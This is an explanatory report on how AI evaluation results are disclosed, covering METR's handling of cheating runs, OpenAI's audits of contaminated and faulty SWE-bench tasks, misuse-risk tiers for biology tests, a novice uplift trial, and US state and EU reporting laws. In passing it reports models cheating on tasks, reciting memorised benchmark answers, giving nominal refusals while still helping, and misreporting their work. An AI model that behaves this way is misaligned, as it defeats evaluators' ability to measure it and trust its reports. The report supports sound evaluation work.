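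Item-level results alone would show both a stolen answer and an honest solution as successes, so someone has to read the transcripts to decide which runs involved cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If METR published its reviewers' decisions for each run, readers could recalculate the horizon under different rules. They would still need the transcripts to judge whether METR had missed any cheating or been too strict, particularly as METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

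METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It had no such estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still reported all three figures. This was more useful than publishing nothing or only the usual figure of 11.3 hours, because readers could see how much the result depended on one decision.

### Two audits of public coding tests

Readers can examine even more when the tasks are public. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own fix passes tests it wasn't shown. OpenAI had experienced engineers screen the problems before releasing the benchmark in 2024.

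OpenAI's February 2026 audit found many faults that the screening had missed. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a function name that the bug report didn't mention, so a correct repair with a different name failed. Others checked for repairs to bugs that weren't in the report.

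About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them couldn't score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty problems may partly explain the recent slowdown in progress.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the bug report didn't clearly call for, but GPT-5.2's chain of thought referred to the software's developers adding this parameter in about the next version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, and a separate model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. All three models reproduced original repairs or details of the problem descriptions for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced both the description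 and the repair.

The recitations prove exposure, but a reader can't tell from them how many points each model gained from it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers working separately judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

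The top score of 80.3% looks suspicious because, even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound. The model must have passed some broken ones. Some may have had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, but the agents reported that fault in only 4.1% of tasks, too few to account for the gap. The model must therefore also have passed tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required, or remembered it.

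OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use, but others can check its criticism of SWE-bench Verified because the tasks are public. Epoch AI, for example, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Outsiders could not have audited a private benchmark this way, and FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for 19 months. But if the SWE-bench tasks had been private too, models would have had far less chance to learn the answers.

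### Ways to publish without teaching the answers

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's owner puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of those files. Adding a canary takes very little effort, but it only works if developers filter carefully and everyone who copies a task also copies the string. A canary would not have kept SWE-bench Verified out of training data, because its problems and fixes were already online in ordinary code and release notes that had no canary.

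Encryption protects files from the programs that collect text for training. An evaluator can publish transcripts in an encrypted archive and print the password on the same page. A person can then open the archive in seconds, but a program that only gathers text won't. METR zips its RE-Bench solutions on a similar principle, and it asks people to report any unzipped copies they find online, since even one could expose the solutions to these programs.

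An evaluator can also publish an encrypted log with its result and release the key later. Readers can't check anything until they have the key, but they can then confirm that the log is the one posted with the result. This stops the evaluator from quietly changing its records.

Under controlled access, the owner lets approved researchers see the material if they promise not to share it. The researchers can look for bad questions without putting the answers online, but everyone else has to trust them. METR requires any company that hosts an open-source model for METR's private tasks to retain no data.

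*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing test items can even reduce contamination, because developers can remove test material from their training data only if they know what it is. This is persuasive for careful developers, but publication also gives careless or dishonest ones a copy of the test that they could train on.

The paper also accepts hidden questions, verified access and delayed release as compromises. Delay looks particularly suitable for tests that become outdated as quickly as SWE-Bench Pro. If scores rise from 23% to 80% in eight months, the test's owner loses little by publishing everything after a year. Some hazardous biological and cyber material would still be unsafe to publish then.

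### Mathematics that anyone can check

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without these proofs could contain errors.

A reader can check a Lean proof by downloading the file and running Lean, without access to the model, its transcripts or its training data. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or on the author's honesty.

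In August, OpenAI had released ten results in a similar form, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript was 249 pages long and the accompanying Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved.

A reader still has to check that the theorem in the file is the one OpenAI claims to have proved, because a careless translation into Lean can turn a hard statement into an easy or meaningless one. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. But an expert can check the statement and its definitions much faster than they can check a 249-page argument.

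An expert has to read the arguments in the manuscripts without Lean proofs to check them. When OpenAI attempted a set of ten research problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". If 200 manuscripts lacked formal proofs and each took a specialist a week to review, the work would take one person about four years.

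A reader can't judge how good the model is at mathematics from a proof alone, even a perfect one. OpenAI said that finding each of August's solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its prices. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems to get those ten solutions, the real cost of each would have been $20,000. Checking a proof in Lean also wouldn't show how much help the model had. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and that OpenAI was also releasing the model's "narration of its thinking process". A narration is weaker evidence of what happened than a transcript, though it may be easier to follow.

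### What OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose

Most evaluations produce nothing as easy to check as a Lean proof, so readers depend on the evaluator's description of the test. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI lists six things it thinks reports should disclose where security and confidentiality allow. The table applies the list to the invented hacking test in which a model scored 58%.

| What the playbook asks for | What the evaluator would write |
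|---|---|
| The claim being tested | Whether 58% estimates the most the model can do, compares it with other models, or tests its safeguards |
| The content of the test | Forty hacking puzzles, with the skills they require |
| The system tested | The exact model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards |
| The budget | Ten attempts per puzzle, the token limit, the time and the cost |
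| How the evaluator drew out the model's ability | Why this harness was suitable, and how closely the test reflects the wider claim |
| Checks on validity | How often the model refused, cheated, recognised the test or already knew the answers, and how this affected the score |

OpenAI also wants evaluators to call a score a lower bound if performance was still improving when the budget ran out. It asks them to consider the expected cost per success where possible, because an attack that works one time in fifty may still be worth trying if attempts are cheap. If evaluators disqualify some successes for cheating, OpenAI wants them to explain which ones, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR did much of this for GPT-5.6 Sol a month later.

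These are good requirements, and readers of a report that met them would have known that refusals lowered the 58%. But the requirements don't include error bars, item-level results or transcripts. A reader would know how the evaluator ran the test but couldn't compare two models puzzle by puzzle or look for cheating that the evaluator had missed.

The omission could have lasting effects, because OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into practical criteria for assessors. If those criteria followed the playbook's list, an evaluator could meet them without releasing results for individual tasks.

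## When does the risk of misuse justify withholding results?

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to describe their tests only where security and confidentiality allow. For most subjects, evaluators can publish nearly everything without creating a security risk. But if a test measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, the record of a successful run may help a reader do the same.

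The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of two dangers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. An information hazard arises when published facts help someone cause harm. An attention hazard arises when a report merely alerts people to a kind of harm they hadn't considered. How serious either danger is depends on what the evaluator publishes.

| What the evaluator discloses | What an attacker gains | How long the danger lasts |
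|---|---|---|
| That the model has the capability | Little, except a hint about which model to try | Usually small from the start |
| How the evaluator drew it out | Possibly a working way around the safeguards | Until the developer fixes the weakness |
| The questions | An idea of which obstacles experts think matter | Indefinitely in biology |
| The model's answers | Instructions | Indefinitely in biology, or until a patch in hacking |

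Publishing a model's score rarely helps an attacker, who can test the model directly if it is available and can't use it if it isn't. The main exception is a comparison that shows which model has the weakest safeguards, and the Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to such models. This caution matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't recall.

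Some details of how a capability was drawn out are much riskier to publish than others. It is safe to publish that each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards works for anyone who copies it.

Answers are the most dangerous material to publish, and even a refusal can contain one. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on designing proteins with specialised biological software. The model would often begin "I can't help with that. However…" and then help with a less overtly dangerous task. Sometimes this help would have met the original request. On one task the model stated a refusal in every run and still scored points. SecureBio quoted one of these replies in its report but blanked out the purpose of the design and the names of the recommended tools, so readers could see how the refusal failed without learning which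 tools to use.

Hacking results differ from biology results because people can repair software. Readers could learn general hacking techniques from transcripts of the invented test of 40 puzzles, but the target systems are deliberately weak and nobody depends on them. If a model attacks an unknown flaw in a real operating system, as Claude Mythos Preview did, the transcript is dangerous until users install a fix. No such fix exists for a method of making a biological virus more harmful, so waiting a year doesn't make it safe to publish.

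### The Forum's three tiers

The Forum's brief draws on discussions with experts and reflects the preliminary thinking of its member companies. It recommends publishing the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. It also recommends publishing one sample question from any benchmark used, with details such as the name of the virus removed.

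The next tier is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. They may see full threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques evaluators used to improve a model's performance.

The last tier covers specific weaknesses in a model, details of its training data, and private datasets. Only those who need this material to manage the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency, should see it. The Forum would let information about a weakness circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

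Many of the Forum's experts wanted the techniques for improving performance to be public, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put them in the middle tier. It suggests publishing a less detailed description, such as the number of hours the evaluators spent.

The tiers can also change with the result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should be more open when it claims a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the developer has less to withhold. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level.

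Withholding detailed results only when a model is dangerous is sensible for any single report, but it would distort the public record. Readers would get detailed evidence about the safe models and almost none about the dangerous ones, and might come to think that tests usually give reassuring results. Publishing the score in both cases would remove most of this bias at little risk.

### STREAM and the system cards

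McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting results from benchmarks that measure dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and marked, how the evaluator got the best performance from the model, the results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting the minimum.

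STREAM grades the reporting, not the model or the test. A developer could get full marks for describing a poor test of a dangerous model, as long as readers could tell that the test was poor. STREAM also gives credit only for information in the report itself, even if readers could find the rest in someone else's paper.

Under STREAM, a developer may leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that party about them. McCaslin and colleagues also use an invented example to show how to publish a dangerous question safely. The question asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the steps of the answer, but leave enough for readers to see that the question requires a long technical protocol, and they add that its difficulty is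 about average for the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing them on 23 criteria. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one card for at least one test, and another eight were each partly met by at least one card. No card met the other seven.

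| System card | Best result for any one test (criteria at least partly met) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard. Usually two of them scored each test separately, and they let the companies object before settling the grades. The companies couldn't have followed STREAM, because it came out after their cards. But Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed cards available, so the industry overall was probably doing worse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no biological or chemical results for DeepSeek's R1.

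None of the three cards included a sample question, and none fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities. The missing question is harder to excuse, because the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had already advised publishing one. Its *Publications* page dates the tiers containing that advice to 18 March 2025, about a month before the first of these cards.

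### Canada's principles and the international network

The Forum wants information to circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that it won't cause harm. ISED instead treats maximum transparency as the default. Its post, by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, asks every evaluator to disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

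If a dataset explains how to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, the evaluator should withhold it but describe how it was created and checked, and could add made-up examples. The evaluator might share the contents with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards should send it securely to the developer or a suitable government institute instead of publishing it. ISED also wants evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the details they publish, since several harmless facts may together reveal a method.

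| Material | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Public, at least in summary | Public, with uncertainty | Public, with uncertainty |
| Sample question | Public, with dangerous details removed | Public, with dangerous details removed | Made-up examples if real ones are unsafe |
| How the evaluator drew out the capability | Trusted networks, with an outline for the public | Public, or a third party vouches for the sensitive parts | Public, except for methods of defeating safeguards |
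| Full set of dangerous questions | Only those who need it to manage the risk | Not required | Vetted recipients only |
| A specific weakness in a model | Only those who need it, until it is fixed | Not required | The developer and trusted bodies |

The principles are one institute's view, and the international network it belongs to has agreed on less. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, records the members' agreement that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work, report each test separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members did not settle what evaluators should share when openness might help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

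According to UK AISI, the Canadian post appeared as one member's answer to this question when the network met again in Seoul. ISED itself says evaluators are still debating how much of a test to withhold.

### A restricted test with public scores

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment has failed. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop it. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

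SecureBio restricts access to the test questions but publishes the scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, and METR (2026) notes that it did better than 94% of the experts. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and beat every expert who had taken the test. These scores wouldn't help anyone grow a virus, but a government could use them to decide how urgently to tighten controls on laboratory supplies.

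SecureBio does the same with a more sensitive test, on pathogens that an expert panel identified as especially concerning for misuse, including poxviruses and influenza viruses that evade immunity. It published GPT-5.5's score of 64.7% and described the subject in general terms. The SecureBio dashboard now shows all its scores, covering nine companies and more than three years.

Contamination is at least as strong a reason as misuse to restrict the virology questions, and it may be the main one. The test covers techniques that could be used for good or harm, but it leaves out openly hazardous material. For tests it keeps private, SecureBio gives developers no solutions and reports only overall scores, so that they can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them. It also keeps a separate held-out set that it shares with nobody.

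Withholding all question-level data prevents outsiders from comparing how two models did on each question. A list of which questions each model got right, without the text, would be useless to an attacker, but it could still help a developer that had seen the questions on its own servers.

Even when a score is safe to publish, readers need to know how the evaluator got it. The o3 system card reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio used its recommended format, in which a model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI couldn't have known about it. But OpenAI could have added, without risk to anyone, a sentence warning readers how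 the format might limit the scores.

### The novice laboratory trial

A model that outscores virologists on written tests may still be little help to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the largest trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

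Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

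The paper describes each task and the exact standard for passing it. The team also released the statistical plan, the code for the analysis and for assigning participants, and Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The paper's list of available material doesn't include participants' conversations with the models. At the reported average of 23 prompts per person per day, these would contain roughly 65,000 prompts, which somebody would have to screen for hazards and personal details before release. Without the conversations, outsiders can't check the finding that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, or judge whether better prompting would have avoided the errors.

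Under the Forum's tiers, more of this would have stayed private. The detailed methods of uplift studies, as these trials are called, would be shared only with trusted networks or not at all. Yet the Forum helped pay for this trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The details were fairly safe to publish because the researchers built the tasks from harmless stand-ins, including a virus that doesn't cause disease. This made the trial less realistic but let them explain what they had done.

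The advisory board consisted of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, and a second funder, Sentinel Bio, also had a seat. It is reasonable to ask such a board whether a paper is dangerous. But the result was fairly comforting for AI companies, so the case doesn't show what the board would have done with an alarming one. If AI had made novices five times as successful, the risk of misuse and the risk to the companies' reputation would both have been reasons to withhold the result.

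Publication had a measurable benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and skilled amateur forecasters gave a much narrower range of estimates of biological risk after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. It isn't clear how much of the narrowing was due to the trial.

The paper came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants had started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and received GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. By February, the researchers could cite system cards for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. They warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Analysis and writing can take six months, so the delay may have had nothing to do with misuse.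 Still, delay is a poor way to handle this kind of finding, because six months made the result much less useful to policymakers and would hardly have reduced the danger of publishing a hazardous laboratory method.

### Can misuse be a cover for commercial secrecy?

A developer could cite misuse to withhold something that is valuable or embarrassing but not dangerous. The Forum's tiers would make this easy, because an outsider who learns only the tier can't tell whether the reason is misuse or commercial interest. Methods can go in the middle tier if they are "too sensitive" or if they are proprietary, and training data belongs in the most private tier because of both misuse and "proprietary concerns".

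Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left certain techniques out of the system cards because the techniques could help attackers or were commercially valuable. Both reasons are plausible, and both could apply to the same paragraph. A developer can also give the wrong reason for a deletion, as METR found with one of Anthropic's.

The risk of misuse doesn't justify many of the omissions in the model cards. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts' scores were already in public papers, so repeating them would not have helped an attacker or a competitor. The omission made the model look less alarming than it was, though haste or habit explains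 it at least as well as a wish to hide something.

Readers can help test a developer's claim that publishing a detail would risk misuse by checking what other developers have published. OpenAI and Anthropic both published human scores for the virology test, while Google published error bars that the other two left out. If one company publishes a kind of detail without causing harm, another needs a specific reason to call the same kind of detail dangerous.

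Some of the companies' conduct is evidence against the suspicion that they use the risk of misuse as an excuse to withhold results. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, and SecureBio reported that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals. The trial's participants also used models without the usual safety classifiers, and staff from several AI companies helped design and run it. A company that mainly wanted to hide its models' biological abilities would probably not have helped outsiders measure them.

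The best way to handle details that remain private is to let a third party read them. Someone who sees the full text can tell whether a deletion hides the name of a pathogen or a poor result. STREAM relies on such a third party, and Reed and colleagues want the third party to state publicly whether the developer's methods followed best practice. Disclosure laws that permit redactions raise the same problem, so somebody has to check the stated reason for those redactions too.

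SecureBio's rules make such checks less dependent on the developer's opinion. To decide what is hazardous, it uses a list of requests that it thinks models should refuse, consults people from universities, civil society and government, or does both. Developers can identify confidential business information in a draft, but they can't remove results for being unfavourable. Like METR in its redaction summary statements, SecureBio tells readers whether anything it removed affects its conclusions.

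Sharing the details with a third party only partly substitutes for publishing them. A single trusted reader of a secret biology test could miss faulty questions, as happened with FrontierMath. The reader also has to be independent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. A statement confirming only that a third party received the details is worth much less than one confirming that they were sound.

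Developers could make the third party's work more useful by giving a separate reason for each omission, such as misuse, contamination or commercial value. The third party could then confirm or dispute each reason without revealing the withheld material. A developer with a good reason would lose very little by doing this.

In rare cases even the main finding may be too dangerous to publish. The Forum gives the example of a result that confirms a specific new biological threat. Governments would need to know about it and the public might have to wait, but the developer could still publish the model's overall risk level.

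## What must be published by law, and what do governments publish themselves?

Developers face no legal penalty for breaking the promises they made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, but laws have begun to impose binding requirements. *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of certain test results by the day they release a frontier model.

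The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows much of California's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

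Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer powerful general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act gives little detail on testing and reporting, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can comply with the Act's safety rules. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. The European Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

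| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must report test results | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
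| What triggers a report | Making a new or substantially modified model available for others to use | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | Putting a model on the EU market |
| Who reads it | The public, while a state office gets confidential summaries about internal use | Same as California | Same as California, while an auditor sees unredacted material | The EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary under certain conditions |
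| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | Same as California | Same as California | From the public summary, details that would weaken safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

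### Public summaries and confidential reports

The American laws rely mainly on public summaries, while the EU relies mainly on a confidential report to a regulator. Anyone can compare a public summary with other evidence, but the developer writes it knowing that competitors will read it. A confidential report can include far more detail, but the public has to trust the regulator to understand it and act on it.

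California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the developer needs the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

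These filings cover the period before release that METR worried about, and they come close to a fixed reporting schedule. But the public never sees them. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the state's public-records law doesn't apply to them.

For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without releasing it, so SB 53 didn't require a public report on the model. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using it internally, the company owed the state a summary of that assessment. A Californian who wanted to know how often the model had misreported its work could not get the summary through a public-records request, and the summary might not include that figure anyway.

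New York's officials may pass summaries about internal use to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this for reports of incidents and reports from employees, but doesn't mention summaries about internal use. New York's act also seems to cite the wrong section. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The legislature clearly meant to keep them private, though someone requesting one could try to argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

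### What California requires on release day

Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report before or when it "deploys" a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a developer can send a model to METR for testing without having to publish a report.

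This definition would have settled some of the arguments of 2025. Google explained the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental", but that label makes no difference under SB 53 if customers can use the model. Restricting access doesn't remove the duty to publish a report either. A report would have been due for Claude Mythos Preview because outside organisations were using it for their own work, even though most people couldn't try it.

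The law is less helpful with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card because it was "not a frontier model". SB 53 doesn't rely on the company's opinion. It sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for training, including any earlier training that the new model builds on. This is a better test, but developers often keep the amount of computing secret, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a missing report is a violation. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when it recommends changes to the definitions each year.

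The developer also keeps some discretion over updates. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

All frontier developers must publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Only large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They can do all this in a system card. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish any test results, even if its model is equally powerful.

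The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

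A model that helps with a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't obviously fit any of these. In the invented example, the developer would have to summarise the result of its test of 40 hacking puzzles if it used the test to assess the risk of autonomous attacks. Even then, it could probably comply by writing that the model "remains below our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks", without giving the 58%, because the word "summaries" sets no minimum level of detail.

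Another clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to a company that published three reassuring results and hid a fourth, alarming one. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Because it covers only catastrophic risk, it wouldn't apply to a developer that tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena and published the best score, or one that shelved a study of jobs.

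### What the state laws do for outside evaluators

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches using outside evaluators, and to state in each release-day report how far they were involved. It doesn't require developers to use any, so a developer could meet the second requirement by stating that no outside evaluator tested the model. That statement would still be useful, because when a card doesn't mention outside testing, readers can't tell whether any took place.

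The three state laws also give evaluators no right to publish. A developer with the right to approve publication can say in its transparency report that METR tested the model, summarise the result in its own words, and still refuse to let METR publish its own account. If the developer's summary were misleading, the state attorney general could sue, but METR might need the developer's permission to explain publicly what was wrong with it.

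California protects some reports by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a confidentiality agreement or other contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. This section of the act doesn't cover an evaluator from METR or Apollo, even one who has read the same transcripts, because they work for another organisation. It also doesn't protect an employee who takes the information to an outside evaluator or a newspaper.

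Illinois has nearly the same rule. New York's amended act contains no protection for whistleblowers, who would have to rely on other laws.

### Redaction under the state laws

All three states allow a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

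A developer can't lawfully redact a result to avoid embarrassment, because reputation isn't on the list of permitted reasons. But a developer's stated reason can be wrong, as METR found with Anthropic's, and neither California nor New York provides for routine checks of that reason against the deleted text. Keeping the text for five years does mean that the evidence should still exist if the attorney general sues.

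Developers may rarely need to use these rules, because a developer that wants to keep a result private can usually write a shorter summary, which requires no redaction or explanation. The rules would matter much more if the laws required developers to publish full evaluation reports.

### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, large developers covered by SB 315 will have to let an auditor check their compliance each year. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and can forbid copying or taking notes.

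The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the quality of the developer's internal controls, the auditor's method and the information reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and a high-level summary.

This partly meets the need for someone independent to read the secret evidence. An auditor who has seen the unredacted results can tell whether the public summary was misleading and whether each redaction was necessary. But the auditor is checking compliance with the law, and a developer could comply fully by publishing an accurate summary of weak tests. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic went further and judged the evidence itself.

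The developer also redacts the audit report. The Illinois General Assembly didn't require anything like METR's redaction summary statements. Even the state is entitled to see the report only "with redactions". The auditor, who is bound by confidentiality, may therefore be the only outsider who can compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

The act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payments that depend on the audit's results. It doesn't define "financial interest", so someone would have to decide whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic counts.

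### The European model report

A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office a "model report" when it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and includes all evaluation results relevant to the risk. It also describes how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the model's scores compare with people's scores where that comparison makes sense.

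The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any individual runs that were important for understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for more. No state law in the table requires companies to share anything this close to a transcript, even privately with a regulator.

Five samples can miss behavior that occurs in only a small share of runs. In the invented hacking test, the regulator would receive at least five of the 400 runs. If the model had refused a key step in a third of its runs, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the five showed a refusal. If it had cheated in a tenth of its runs, the chance of seeing any cheating would be only 41%. A regulator that suspected a problem would need to use its power to request more samples.

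The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and the company can leave out commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken the safeguards.

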